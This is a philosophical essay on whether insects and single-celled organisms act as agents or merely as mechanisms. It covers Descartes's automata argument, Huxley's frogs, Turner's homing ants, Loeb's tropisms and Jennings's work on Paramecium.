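# Mechanism, prediction and agency in insects and other simple organisms

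## What is being asked about the ant that turns left

An ant walking along a twig comes to a fork and takes the left branch. Biologists can study how its sense organs, nerves and legs produced the turn, and they can try to predict which way the next ant will go. Philosophers of action, who study the difference between what someone does and what merely happens to them, also ask whether the ant did something or whether a turn just took place in it. The same question arises for flies, worms and single cells. Such organisms make good test cases because they are simple enough for researchers to hope for a complete account of how they work, and it is not obvious what calling them agents would add to that account.

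It helps to pull four questions apart:

1. What caused the turn?
2. Could anyone have predicted it?
3. Did the ant turn, or did the turn only happen in it?
4. Did the ant feel anything?

People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Someone who finds the smell that caused the turn may conclude that the ant did nothing, and someone who fails to predict the turn may conclude that the ant made a free choice. Neither conclusion follows without much more argument.

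### What caused the turn

An ant's nervous system consists of neurons, cells that take in signals from the senses or from one another and pass them on, often as brief electrical pulses. A neuron's firing rate is the number of pulses it sends per second, which changes as the animal smells, sees and moves. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. It shows where signals can travel but not which neurons are active at a given moment, so a researcher who wants to know why this ant turned left just now would also want recordings of its neural activity.

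A mechanistic explanation accounts for a behaviour by the parts that produce it, what each part does and how they are connected. Many philosophers of science now use a deliberately undemanding definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for it. A mechanistic explanation of the ant's left turn might go like this. Earlier ants have left more pheromone, a chemical that ants lay down and follow, on the left branch, so the left antenna picks up more of it than the right. Neurons behind the left antenna fire faster, the difference reaches the cells that carry commands to the legs, and the right legs take longer strides than the left, so the body swings left. This is only a sketch, but it has the form of a mechanistic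 explanation. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out in *Explanation* that biologists often present such explanations as diagrams or computer simulations rather than as deductions from laws.

The rule "ants turn towards the side with more pheromone" may be true and useful, but it describes only the ant's input and output. Philosophers call this a phenomenal model. As an account of how the ant works, it is about as informative as saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic power. The rule does explain something, though. Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, distinguished explaining an event by what led up to it from explaining it by what underlies it. A balloon expands because someone heated it, and also because the gas molecules inside now strike the skin harder. Similarly, the ant turned left because of the pheromone and because of what its neurons did with it.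 A field biologist who cites the smell and a neuroscientist who cites the wiring are therefore not disagreeing.

An ant's turn can have a mechanism without having been inevitable. Philosophers who use the word "mechanism" now apply it to systems with feedback loops, systems that nobody designed, and systems whose parts behave partly by chance. The word misleadingly suggests clockwork, and in the seventeenth century it stood for the view that all change comes down to bits of matter pushing one another.

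Whether the turn was inevitable is a question about determinism. *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the world as deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes the way things go from then on. This definition applies to the world as a whole. Strictly, smell and wiring did not determine the ant's turn, since a gust of wind or an oncoming nestmate could have prevented it, and the list of possible interruptions has no end. For the turn to follow from the state of things a month earlier, that state would have to include everything within a light-month of the twig, because light from that far away could arrive in time to make a difference. No experiment on ants covers that much ground, so a study that traces a turn to particular neurons is good evidence for a mechanism but little evidence for or against determinism.

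Determinism is also different from fate. An ant fated to reach its nest would get there whichever branch it took, whereas in a deterministic world the ant gets there because it took the left branch.

### Could anyone have predicted it

A prediction is a statement of what an organism will do, made from information available before it acts and scored against a baseline guess. If 70 of every 100 ants at this fork go left, someone who knows nothing else about ants can answer "left" every time and be right 70 per cent of the time, so a model that is right 72 per cent of the time adds only two percentage points. A rule that someone has adjusted to fit turns already on film has not predicted those turns. Experimenters who track real ants and derive turning rules from the pheromone around them face both problems.

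People can predict things well without being able to explain them. A table of sunrise times works equally well for someone who thinks the sun goes round the earth, and a barometer warns of storms without causing them. According to *Babylonian Predictions of Lunar and Solar Eclipse Times*, all 61 of the Babylonian solar eclipse predictions that the study checked correspond to eclipses visible somewhere on earth, though often far from Babylon, and the predicted times were typically within two hours. Yet Toulmin and Goodfield, quoted in Science 2.0's *Prediction vs Understanding*, observe that this work left eclipses "no more intelligible than before". Similarly, someone who watched ants at the fork all summer might learn that nine in ten go left before noon, and use this to predict the next ant's turn, without knowing why they go left.

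One can also understand how something works and be unable to predict it. Marcin Kapitaniak, a doctoral student at the University of Aberdeen, and his co-authors built a three-dimensional model of a die throw, which Inside Science described for general readers. The model uses ordinary mechanics, including gravity, air resistance and the friction of the table. In it, a die that starts with the 1 on top is slightly more likely to land with the 1 on top than with any other number, so a gambler who knows the starting face has a little better than a one-in-six chance of guessing the result. But nobody can use the model to predict a particular throw with certainty, because tiny differences at the start lead to different faces at the end, and nobody at a gaming table knows the starting conditions precisely enough.

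An ant's nervous system could be like the die in this respect. A researcher might find afterwards that a small, brief change in the activity of a few neurons made the ant turn left, and still be no better able to predict its next turn.

People often confuse prediction with determinism, partly because of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1820 he illustrated determinism with an imaginary intelligence that knows every force and position in nature and can therefore foresee the whole future. Nothing inside the world could have such powers. For real observers, determinism and predictability are logically independent. A deterministic process can be impossible to predict, and a process that involves chance can be highly predictable, as it would be if every ant at a fork had a fixed 99 per cent chance of going left.

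### Did the ant turn, or did it only happen

In the thin sense that students of animal behaviour need, a choice is one of several movements open to an organism in its situation. At the fork the ant can go left, go right, stop or turn back, and whichever it does is its choice, whether or not it weighed them up. An ant that a gust has just blown off a leaf has no choice about going down. But "open" is ambiguous. It may mean only that ants like this one, at forks like this one, sometimes go left and sometimes right, which anyone can check by counting. Or it may mean that this very ant, with exactly this brain and exactly this smell in front of it, could have gone right. Nobody can test that, because nobody can put an ant back into exactly the same state.

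Behaviour is goal-directed when it varies with circumstances so as to reach the same outcome. If a pebble blocks an ant's way home, the ant walks around it, and if the pebble is somewhere else, the ant takes a different detour and still gets home. The falling ant makes no such corrections, and if there is a twig underneath it, the fall ends at the twig. But we also attribute goals to things that few people would call agents. In *Do ants do things for reasons?*, a short essay for a blog about ants, Keshav Singh notes that we happily explain a tree's release of pollen by saying that the tree does so in order to reproduce.

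Agency is the capacity of a whole system to act, as opposed to having movements happen in it or to it. The idea goes back to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, he characterised behaviour as self-movement, which has its source in the agent. Walking fits this description and falling does not, although physics applies to both. In the standard modern example, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted a spider whose legs move as it scuttles along with a spider whose legs are being pulled about by a boy. He thought it obvious that only the scuttling spider is doing anything.

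In *Ant-I-Intellectualism*, written for the same blog, Kieran Setiya accepts the contrast but doubts that it tells us much. When a doctor taps my knee, I move my leg, but when she lifts my leg with her hands, she moves it. The reflex kick is therefore something I do, yet it is hardly what anybody has in mind when they ask whether a creature can act. This seems right, and it means that comparing a walking ant with a falling ant shows that the movement came from the ant, but not whether the turn at the fork is more than a reflex.

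Philosophers disagree about how much more an agent needs. Many reserve the word for beings that act intentionally, moved by beliefs and desires, while others apply it to bacteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* treats these as different kinds of agency rather than as rival answers. Singh tests the ant by asking whether it can act for a good or bad reason. Suppose that an ant smells something sweet in a trap, walks over and eats the poison. We can say what drew it there and what it was after. Singh is inclined to think it makes no sense to add that the ant had a bad reason for going, but he says he isn't confident.

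This hesitation does not amount to general scepticism about animal agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes the view that animals are not agents as "moribund", and it says that ants building a nest act in a sense in which a fire burning a log does not. But the arguments behind that verdict draw mostly on chimpanzees, other familiar animals and human infants, and they need further support to apply to an ant. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, attributes part of the difficulty to philosophers' habit of starting with deliberate human action, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds.

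### Did the ant feel anything

Being conscious, in the sense that matters here, means having experiences. For a conscious ant, there would be something it feels like to smell the trail. Feeling and acting don't always occur together. A patient in a dentist's chair feels a great deal while doing very little, and the ant in mid-air might, for all anyone has shown so far, feel the wind. For the opposite case, Setiya remarks that while he naps between paragraphs, it is still true that he is writing an essay and that he knows he is. The example is imperfect, because he isn't typing while asleep, but it does show that knowing what one is doing need not depend on what is passing through one's mind at the time. Setiya argues that if ants represent the world at all, some of those representations may be of what the ants themselves are doing, and may guide their behaviour, without requiring consciousness.

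Some philosophers tie agency and subjectivity more closely together. Helen Steward, who defends animal agency, holds that an agent must have subjectivity, so on her view a creature with no point of view at all could not act. She has to argue for this requirement, because it is not part of what the word "agency" means.

On most accounts, free will and moral responsibility require more than agency. Frankfurt held that persons differ from other agents in caring which of their desires move them. A smoker, for example, can want not to want a cigarette. An ant can go after sugar without caring whether it wants sugar, and if it is an agent, it is one that lacks this concern. Something can also be an agent without being open to blame. Jeff Sebo, in *Can Animals Share Agency* (2013), argues that animals have a kind of agency based on perception rather than on thoughts that could be put into sentences,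 and he leaves open to what extent, if any, they have responsibility or rights.

### Four answers

Suppose researchers know the full mechanism of the turn, from the antenna to the legs. One view is that this leaves no room for agency, because the smell and the neurons caused the whole turn and left nothing for the ant to do. Another is that "agent" is a useful description of certain mechanisms, and that it applies to the ant to the extent that we predict its behaviour well by treating it as wanting food and looking for it. Daniel Dennett named this policy the intentional stance. A third is that agency is a real form of organisation that some mechanisms have and others lack, so the ant acts through its wiring, and explaining the wiring does not rule out agency. A fourth is that agency requires an outcome that was not fixed in advance. Steward takes this view in *Do Animals Have Free Will?*,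 published in The Philosophers' Magazine, where she counts as agents only things with two-way powers, meaning powers either to do something or not to do it.

The people who give the first three answers could all accept a complete account of the ant's wiring and firing rates and still disagree, because their dispute is over what such a mechanism amounts to. Steward's answer depends more on how the world works. If determinism is true and she is right about what agency requires, there are no agents, human beings included. Learning that ants are hard to predict would not help her case much, because dice are also hard to predict and nobody thinks a die could have refrained from landing as it did.

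## Descartes's argument that animals are automata

The view that a full account of an animal's workings leaves the animal nothing to do owes most of its fame to the French philosopher René Descartes. He held that animals are automata. An automaton, in this sense, is a thing whose every movement follows from the arrangement of its parts and from what acts on them, with no mind guiding it. Descartes published his argument in 1637, in Part V of the *Discourse on the Method*. He defended it in letters to the Marquess of Newcastle in 1646 and to the Cambridge philosopher Henry More in 1649, both of which *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013) gives in modern English. It runs roughly as follows:

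1. A body can make the movements that animals make without a mind to direct them.
2. If someone built a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey, nobody could tell it from a monkey.
3. If someone built a machine that looked like a human being, people could still find it out, because it could not answer whatever they said to it and could not act well in every kind of situation.
4. Animals fall short in the same two ways.
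5. Animals therefore have no reason, and they move as machines do.

Many of Descartes's readers already agreed that animals cannot reason. University philosophers, following Aristotle, thought that plants have a soul that makes them feed and grow, animals also have a "sensitive" soul with which they perceive and move, and only humans have a rational one. On this account, a sheep runs from a wolf because its sensitive soul perceives the wolf. Descartes went further and wanted to get rid of the sensitive soul. He also disagreed with the essayist Michel de Montaigne, who argued that animals must reason because they do things that we would need reason to do.

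### Moving without a mind

Descartes's main example was the heart. He thought that blood drips into the heart, where heat makes each drop expand. The expanding blood pushes the entry valves shut and the exit valves open and rushes out into the arteries, and then more blood drips in. He argued that this motion follows from the heart's layout, its heat and the nature of blood as necessarily as a clock's motion follows from its weights and wheels. In fact, the heart is a muscle that squeezes the blood out, but this explanation doesn't require a soul either.

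He explained the movement of the limbs in a similar way. He thought the finest and liveliest part of the blood, which he called animal spirits, flows to the brain and then through the nerves into the muscles. His best evidence that this can happen without thought comes from human beings. People who trip throw out their hands to protect their heads, even after firmly resolving not to. People walk and eat while thinking about something else. In a convulsion, the body moves against the person's will, often more vigorously than when they control it.

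These examples make it plausible that a dog's legs could run without a mind, but they do not explain how a dog chases a rabbit. The theologian Antoine Arnauld found it incredible that light reflected from a wolf into a sheep's eyes could make the sheep flee without any help from a soul. As Newman points out in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine* (2001), the *Discourse* explains the heart and circulation in detail and leaves readers to imagine the rest, so Descartes promises a mechanical explanation of behaviour there but does not give one. Physiologists have since supplied much of that explanation.

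Even if Descartes and his followers had a complete mechanical explanation of animal behaviour, the imaginary monkey-machine would show only that everything a monkey does *could* happen without a soul, not that monkeys have none. Newman argues that Descartes closed this gap with a principle of parsimony, on which we should not believe in things that explain nothing. If blood, nerves and muscles account for the sheep's flight, its sensitive soul explains nothing and we may drop it. Descartes left this step out of the *Discourse*, apparently for tactical reasons. When his follower Regius got into trouble for openly rejecting the entities that university philosophers believed in, Descartes told him that he should merely have called them unnecessary, since his audience would then have dropped them on its own.

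### Two ways to catch a machine

Descartes accepted that a machine could ask what you want when you touch it in one place and cry out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. But he could not conceive of a machine that arranged its words in different ways to reply to the meaning of whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest human being can. We can call this the language test.

The other test concerns versatility. A machine might do some things as well as we do, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its organs rather than from knowledge. Descartes explains that reason is a "universal instrument", useful in every sort of situation, whereas an organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. To cope with all the situations a person meets in life, a machine would need more arrangements than anyone could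 practically fit into it.

Descartes thought that a lack of speech organs could not explain why animals fail the language test. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but cannot show that they are thinking what they say, whereas people born deaf and unable to speak invent their own signs. In the letter to Newcastle, he requires that the words or signs bear on a subject that has come up and that they not express a passion, meaning a state such as fear, hope or hunger. If a magpie has learned to greet its mistress because she always gives it a treat, the greeting doesn't count, since it expresses the bird's wish to eat.

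This condition excludes a lot of human speech, since even a child who asks for the salt is expressing an appetite. Newman asks what Descartes could accept as a remark that suits its context without being a response to anything in it, and finds no clear answer in the texts. Infants are another difficulty, since they fail both tests. Descartes told More that he credited infants with minds only because he saw that they have the same nature as adults. The tests therefore apply to a species as a whole, and a human being who fails them is still credited with a mind because other human beings pass.

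According to *Sensibilità e automatismo negli animali-macchina*, the philosopher Margaret Wilson found that Descartes went from claiming rigorous proof in 1637 to claiming only probability in 1649. In the letter to More, Descartes says that nobody can prove that animals think, but that nobody can prove they don't, because the human mind cannot reach into their hearts. He then argues that worms, flies and caterpillars are more likely to move like machines than to have immortal souls. He had made the same point to Newcastle about oysters and sponges, adding that there is no reason to believe that some animals think without believing that all of them do.

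Descartes treats it as obvious that flies are automata and uses this to argue about dogs. He says very little that bears on whether an ant might be an agent, apart from remarking that an immortal fly is hard to believe in. That remark will persuade only people who accept that whatever thinks must live forever.

### Why great skill counted against reason

Montaigne saw signs of intelligence in the swallows' return at the right time each spring and in the order of the honeybees' hive. Where animals outdo us, he inferred that their faculties might be better than ours. Descartes concluded instead that animals act mechanically, like a clock made only of wheels and springs, which has no intelligence but tells the time better than we can with all our wisdom.

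The clock shows only that skill can exist without reason. To show that a swallow's skill involves no reason, Descartes again relies on his claim that reason is a universal instrument. Newman presents the argument as a reduction to absurdity. If the swallow worked out when to return by reasoning, it should also reason well about other things its body allows it to do, because reason works on any subject. It doesn't, so it does not time its return by reasoning. Descartes similarly observes that dogs and cats scratch at the earth as if to bury their dung but hardly ever bury it. Newman's own example is a wasp that inspects its burrow again each time someone moves the cricket it has left at the entrance, in one case forty times.

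The argument works well against the claim that swallows reason as people do, but less well against the claim that they have a narrower kind of reason. A chess champion who cannot boil an egg still reasons about chess. Descartes could reply that the champion would find some way to cook the egg if she had to, while the swallow has nothing to fall back on, but this shows only that the swallow's ability does not extend to other tasks. The swallow might still weigh one thing against another in the few tasks it does well. Descartes rules this out by assuming that reason is either general or absent, and a swallow's incompetence at other tasks cannot support that assumption.

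### Did he deny feeling, or only thought?

Cottingham, in *A Brute to the Brutes?* (1978), argued against the usual view that Descartes thought animals feel no pain. The claims that animals are machines, that they do not think, and that they feel nothing are distinct. Cottingham accepts that Descartes denied animals thought and language, but finds no commitment to the "monstrous" claim that they feel nothing. Descartes's letters offer support for this reading. In the letter to Newcastle, he speaks of the fear, hope and joy of dogs, horses and monkeys, and he tells More that he does not deny animals sensation, in so far as it depends on a part of the body.

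Newman thinks the last qualification shows that Descartes was not granting animals conscious feeling. Descartes used words such as "hunger" and "pain" both for events in the nerves and for what a person feels when they occur. He speaks of hunger, pain and joy even in an imaginary human-shaped machine that he stipulates has no soul. He also told his friend Marin Mersenne that only the movements occur in animals, not pain in the strict sense. This reading also fits his metaphysics, in which there are two kinds of created thing, bodies and minds, and conscious feeling is a way of thinking. A dog that felt its broken paw would therefore need a mind distinct from its body.

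Newman's account of what Descartes believed seems more convincing to me, but Cottingham is right that calling animals "automata" doesn't settle whether they have feelings. *Descartes on Animals (1992)* reports his point that an automaton is just a machine that runs more or less unaided. It adds that the philosopher Leibniz called the human soul a kind of spiritual automaton, presumably without meaning that people lack feelings. One could therefore agree with Descartes that animals are machines and still hold that they have feelings.

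### Huxley's conscious automata

In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), Thomas Henry Huxley, the English biologist best known for defending Darwin, wrote that seventeenth-century thinkers had proved that living bodies work as mechanisms in some of their activities. But he could not believe that consciousness had begun with human beings, so he proposed that animals are conscious automata.

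Huxley's evidence came largely from frogs. If an experimenter cuts through a frog's spinal cord and puts acid on the skin below the cut, the frog rubs the acid off with the foot on that side. If the experimenter holds that foot, the frog uses the other one. Huxley inferred that the frog felt nothing, because a man with a broken spine doesn't feel a tickle on his feet even though his legs jerk away from it. He also described how a frog that has lost the front part of its brain sits still and will starve rather than feed itself, but swims when thrown into water. When placed on a hand that is slowly turned over, it climbs to keep its balance. If nudged towards a book, it jumps past the book rather than into it.

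Huxley concluded that consciousness in animals is a by-product of the body's workings and cannot change them. The Spectator, reviewing his doctrine in November 1874, quoted his comparison of consciousness to a locomotive's steam-whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing its machinery. The comparison is slightly flawed, since a whistle does use up steam. Huxley extended the claim to people, but insisted that we have free will in the only sense he could understand, which is that in many respects we can do as we like.

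The frogs show that a nervous system can produce quite well-adapted movements after losing the parts that Huxley associated with consciousness. They fall well short of showing that consciousness never does anything in a whole frog. Unlike the whole frog, which catches flies, the damaged frog starves. The missing tissue alone may explain this difference, as Huxley would say, or the feeling of hunger may have contributed. Removing the tissue would also remove the hunger, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

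His claim also bears on agency less than it appears to. If he is right, the frog's feelings do not move its leg, but something in the frog does. The foot goes to where the acid is, and the other foot takes over when the first cannot move. This is fairly good goal-directed behaviour, even though the brain plays no part in it. Anyone who thinks that only a conscious being can act will conclude that the frog did not act. Those who think that action needs the whole animal will also hesitate to call this action, because the cut has left part of the frog working on its own.

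### Does failing the tests show a lack of agency?

An ant surely fails both tests, since it cannot hold a conversation and could not handle most of the situations that people deal with daily. We may conclude that it lacks general reason. But to conclude that it never acts, we also need the premise that a movement is an action only if reason produced it.

Descartes told More that our movements have two sources, the mechanical workings of the body and the thinking mind. Any movement that does not come from the mind therefore comes from the mechanism alone, and counts as something happening in the body, like the way a man throws out his hands when he stumbles. Descartes could not deny that a bee's behaviour serves purposes, but as Newman explains, he attributed those purposes to God, who made the bee. Thomas Aquinas had similarly compared animals to an arrow, which flies to its target as if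 it knew the way because the archer knows it.

Without the two sources, little supports the inference from "no general reason" to "no agency". A baby who reaches for a rattle would fail both tests, yet hardly anyone would say that the reaching merely happens to her. Descartes can attribute a mind to her because adults have minds, but that doesn't make her reaching any more versatile.

In an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, Helen Steward describes *Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders. Observers in an Australian rainforest watched one try in several ways to tempt its prey out of the middle of a web, and fail. It went out of sight for about an hour, reappeared on a rock above the web, let itself down on a thread and swung in to eat the other spider. Steward suggests that instinct set the goal and *Portia* settled on the means. One such observation is not strong evidence,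 since a Cartesian could suppose that the spider has a mechanism for detours, and we would want to know what it does when the rock is in a different place. These doubts are about how flexibly the spider hunts, and its inability to talk, or to do most other things, has no bearing on them.

Some biologists define agency much more broadly, so that even a single cell has it. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé, 2024) defines it as the organism's overall autonomous activity in keeping itself alive and dealing with its surroundings. Descartes allowed that animals are alive, and he could have accepted that they keep themselves alive. But he would have denied that this is what anyone means by acting, and a definition alone cannot prove him wrong.

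The versatility test can help us decide whether an animal is an agent. If an animal repeats a routine whatever happens, we have little reason to say that it is pursuing a goal. We have more reason if it changes its method when the first one fails. But we should test for this by varying the obstacles to one goal, as the frog experimenters did by holding a foot, rather than by asking for competence at everything, as Descartes did.

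### If animals are machines, are we?

Pierre Gassendi, a philosopher who wrote objections to Descartes's *Meditations*, complained that Descartes explained animal behaviour by blind impulse but explained very similar human behaviour quite differently. A century later the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie made this the basis of a book, *Man a Machine* (1747). He praised Descartes for showing that animals are machines and then applied the lesson to people. He argued that human brains and bodies closely resemble those of apes, and that fever, opium, hunger and tiredness alter what a person thinks and wants, as one would expect if thinking were something the body does. He thought a patient teacher might train an ape to use language by the methods then used to teach deaf people. He likened a human being to an elaborate planetary clock and an ape to an ordinary watch. He held that suitably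 organised matter can feel and think, so he could call people machines without denying that they feel.

A Cartesian can answer much of this. Descartes exempted human beings on the basis of what they can do, not their anatomy, which he agreed was like that of animals. In 1747 nobody had taught an ape to converse. The effects of fever and opium don't settle the matter either. Descartes held that the soul is joined to the body far more closely than a pilot to a ship, and a soul that acts through the body could perform badly when the body is impaired, even if the soul itself is unharmed.

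The weak point in this answer is the step from what people can do to what no machine could do. Descartes supported this step by saying that an organ needs a separate arrangement for each action. But in the 1640s Blaise Pascal built an adding machine with a few wheels that could add numbers nobody had prepared it for, so one arrangement can serve for many different tasks. Whether some arrangement could serve for conversation was an open question, and language models have made it much harder to argue that none could. Descartes also called a fully versatile machine practically impossible, and Newman argues that he did not mean to limit what machines God could build. If so, a person who passes both tests might be a machine that God built. To rule this out, Descartes needs his separate argument, in the *Meditations*, that the mind is a different kind of thing from the body.

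Parsimony causes trouble for Descartes here too. If we should deny that dogs have feelings because we can explain their behavior without them, we should also deny human feelings wherever the body can manage without them, as when someone snatches their hand from a flame. Newman believes that Descartes's account of human agency supplies a reply, but does not develop it. The obvious reply is that each of us knows our own pain directly and did not infer it to explain something else. But this means a feeling can be real even if it explains no behavior, so being able to explain a dog's behavior without feelings is a poor reason to deny that it has them.

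As Steward remarks, few Western philosophers now believe in an immaterial soul, and many have extended Descartes's mechanical picture of animals to people. Those who do so must hold either that people never act or that some mechanisms can act. If some mechanisms can act, an ant's being a mechanism does not by itself show that it does not act.

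## Reflexes, tropisms and fixed routines: are insects driven by stimuli?

The simplest mechanism that could control an ant would pair each stimulus with one fixed response. A stimulus is anything that triggers an animal's senses, such as a smell or a flash of light, and a reflex is a fixed response to a particular stimulus. An ant that worked only by reflexes would turn left whenever the left branch smelled stronger, whether or not it had eaten and however often it had come that way before. Around 1900, several biologists thought that insects work more or less like this. Others looked for cases where insects, and even single cells, responded differently to the same stimulus, and some of their results were still disputed a century later.

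### Do ants follow their trails by reflex?

The German physiologist Albrecht Bethe argued in 1898 that ants and bees are reflex machines. He thought an ant gets home because the smell of the trail triggers each stretch of its walk, not because it knows the way. When he rotated a section of trail by 180 degrees, the ants stopped on reaching it. He inferred that a trail smells different in each direction, so smell alone could direct some ants out and others back.

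The Swiss psychiatrist Auguste Forel, who also studied ants, objected in *Ants and Some Other Insects* that Bethe and his allies assumed unknown forces whenever their explanations failed. He also noted that they thought minds begin with the vertebrates, whereas Descartes's followers had treated all animals as mindless machines.

The English naturalist John Lubbock had already found that ants can keep their direction in a way that a trail underfoot cannot explain. He let them walk across a rotating table. According to *Interpretation Of These Rules*, a chapter by the French entomologist E. L. Bouvier, when Lubbock turned the table 180 degrees, the ants turned by the same amount and kept to their original direction. Any scent on the table had turned with it, so ants following only the scent would have gone the wrong way. Bouvier guessed that the ants' eyes register the rotation. If so, the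 ants were still responding to a stimulus, but not the one Bethe had in mind.

The American zoologist Charles Henry Turner tested the reflex theory more thoroughly in *The homing of ants* (1907). His ants had to carry pupae (young between the larval and adult stages) from a cardboard platform down a cardboard incline to the nest's island. He followed single ants through dozens of trips, at least 67 in one case, and plotted a learning curve for each.

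While an ant was on the stage, Turner would swap the incline for a fresh one. One ant met white, smooth black, velvety black, red, green, purple, yellow and blue inclines in succession. For another, he laid a band of clove oil, cedar oil or the solvent xylol across the middle. No ant had left a trail on a fresh piece of cardboard, so an ant that needed the trail's smell to trigger its next steps should have got stuck at the top. Turner's ants kept making their trips through repeated swaps. During one series of trips, an ant walked almost straight from the foot of the incline to the side of the nest, then went round it to the left or the right, not always along the same path. Turner also moved the lamp from one side of the stage to another and found that the direction of the light affected how the ants travelled.

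He concluded that ants are more than reflex machines and that memories of past experience guide them. The swapped inclines give only limited support for this, because the stage and the island kept whatever scent the ants had left there, and an ant might cross a strange incline because it is the only way down. The learning is harder for Bethe to explain. On its first 23 trips, one ant carried the pupae only to the foot of the incline, where other workers picked them up. Later it took them all the way to the nest. By then it had the experience of those 23 trips, while the cardboard and the pupae had stayed much the same.

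Bouvier, in *Turner's Circling*, describes another habit that is hard to explain if ants follow a trail to the nest entrance. Returning ants march straight towards the nest, but near it they hesitate and walk in circles or winding arcs until they come upon the entrance. Bethe could have explained each of these findings by adding another reflex, such as a response to light or slope, but adding a memory of the individual ant's earlier trips would have meant giving up the claim that the stimulus determines the response.

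### How light turns an insect

The German-born physiologist Jacques Loeb, who worked in the United States, gave a much more detailed account of how a stimulus might drive an insect. He called the process a tropism, which was the botanists' word for the way a plant bends towards a window. In his use, a tropism is a forced turning of the body towards or away from a stimulus such as light. He distinguished it from a reflex, which he thought of as the response of an isolated part of the body. In an insect that goes towards light, it works as follows:

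1. The insect's left and right sides match. When both eyes receive equal light, the muscles on the two sides are equally tense and the insect walks straight.
2. Light from the left strikes the left eye harder and speeds up the chemical reactions inside it.
3. This change travels through the nerves and brain and raises the tension in the muscles that turn the body to the left.
4. The nervous system goes on sending equal walking signals to both sides, but the tenser muscles respond more strongly, so the insect veers left.
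5. Once the insect faces the light, its eyes receive equal light again, the tension evens out and it walks straight ahead. If it strays, the same process brings it back.

In Loeb's account, light lowers the tension in the muscles that would turn a light-avoiding insect towards the lamp, so the insect turns away. An insect's eyes are equally lit whether it faces directly towards the lamp or directly away from it, so this mechanism does not explain why a light-seeking insect never walks off into the dark. To explain that, Loeb relied on observations that light from behind stops light-seeking insects from moving forwards and sometimes makes them start to somersault backwards.

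Loeb's favourite example was the young caterpillar of *Porthesia chrysorrhoea*, which wakes hungry in spring at the bottom of a shrub and has to reach the new leaves at the top. Light from the sky leads it up to the buds. When Loeb put these caterpillars in a test tube pointing at a window, they crawled to the window end and stayed there until they starved, even with their favourite leaves close behind them. He called them slaves of the light. They followed the direction of the light rather than its brightness. When he arranged the tube so that sunshine fell on the far end and the window end lay in shade, they crawled out of the sunshine and into the shade, towards the window.

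Caterpillars that had already eaten responded little or not at all to the light from the window. This helps the caterpillar, which has to crawl down again once it has finished the top leaves. Loeb attributed the change to the chemical effects of feeding, and there is no reason to doubt an explanation of this kind. But even in his showcase example, the effect of light depended on whether the caterpillar had eaten.

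Experiments by another physiologist, Walter Garrey, supported the link between eye and muscle. He painted over one eye of robber flies. The legs on the side of the open eye bent, the legs on the other side stretched out, and the flies circled towards the open eye. In *Light and the Muscle Tonus of Insects*, Garrey also reports that the size of the circles changed with the brightness of the light. He left the paint on some flies for two or three days and then cracked it off. The eye that had been in the dark was now more sensitive, and the flies circled towards it for an hour or more, although both eyes were getting the same light. This counts against the idea that the flies circled to get away from a dark patch, because they kept circling after the patch had gone.

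Other animals fitted Loeb's scheme less well. Dolley repeated the eye-covering experiment on butterflies in 1916 and found that under a powerful beam they sometimes circled and sometimes travelled at an angle, in a straight or winding line, towards the side of the good eye. He counted this as evidence against Loeb. In *Physical Interpretation Of Phototropism*, Bouvier took it as largely favourable to Loeb, since the muscles on that side were still the more active. Dolley's view seems stronger, because a one-eyed butterfly that flies straight must be making up for the imbalance somehow, and Loeb's five steps don't explain how. The transparent larva of the midge *Corethra*, which swims by flicking its body and recoiling, doesn't fit either. When light comes from one side, it contracts the muscles on the darker side and the recoil carries it towards the light, whereas under Loeb's steps it would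 tense the muscles on the lit side.

Loeb thought the best proof would be a machine that did the same thing, and the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. had built one. It was a box on three wheels with two light-sensitive selenium cells for eyes. When light fell on only one cell, an electromagnet turned the steering wheel until the other cell was lit too, so the machine followed a hand torch around the room. Loeb concluded that we have no more reason to attribute curiosity or pleasure to a moth than to Hammond's machine. On the question of feeling, though, the machine, like Descartes's imaginary monkey, shows only that such movements *could* happen without it. More usefully, the machine shows that Loeb's theory was definite enough for an engineer to build a device from it.

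Loeb applied the theory even to behaviour that depends on memory. He watched a wasp of the genus *Ammophila*, which stores paralysed caterpillars in a burrow for its young, dragging a caterpillar along a pavement below a garden wall. It tried several times to climb the wall and kept falling. Then it followed the wall to the neighbouring yard, which had none, crawled in, squeezed through a fence into the garden, dropped the caterpillar and flew to a flower bed with two small holes in it. Loeb classed the return to the burrow as a tropism and attributed it to the "orienting effect" of the wasp's memory of where the burrow was. This treats the memory as a stimulus like light, but light can orient an animal only while it is present, whereas the wasp was steering by something it had learned earlier. Its detour also looks like goal-directed behaviour, since it changed its route when the wall stopped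 it and carried on towards the same place.

### The cell that tries something else

Loeb's main opponent in America was the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings. In *Reactions to Heat and Cold in the Ciliate Infusoria*, Jennings observed that nearly everyone explained movements towards or away from a stimulus by saying that the stimulus makes the limbs on one side work harder than those on the other. He found that *Paramecium*, a single cell that swims by beating tiny hairs called cilia, instead backs up when it swims suddenly into colder water, then sets off at a new angle because its cilia are lopsided. Many cells doing this will gather in the warmer water even though none of them turned towards it.

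Loeb conceded that some of these gatherings were probably not tropisms, but he complained that talk of animals "selecting" among random movements would mean nothing to a physicist. He had a point about the wording, since backing up and setting off at a new angle is itself a fixed response to a stimulus. The behavior of *Paramecium* therefore counted against Loeb's particular mechanism but did little to weaken the reflex theory.

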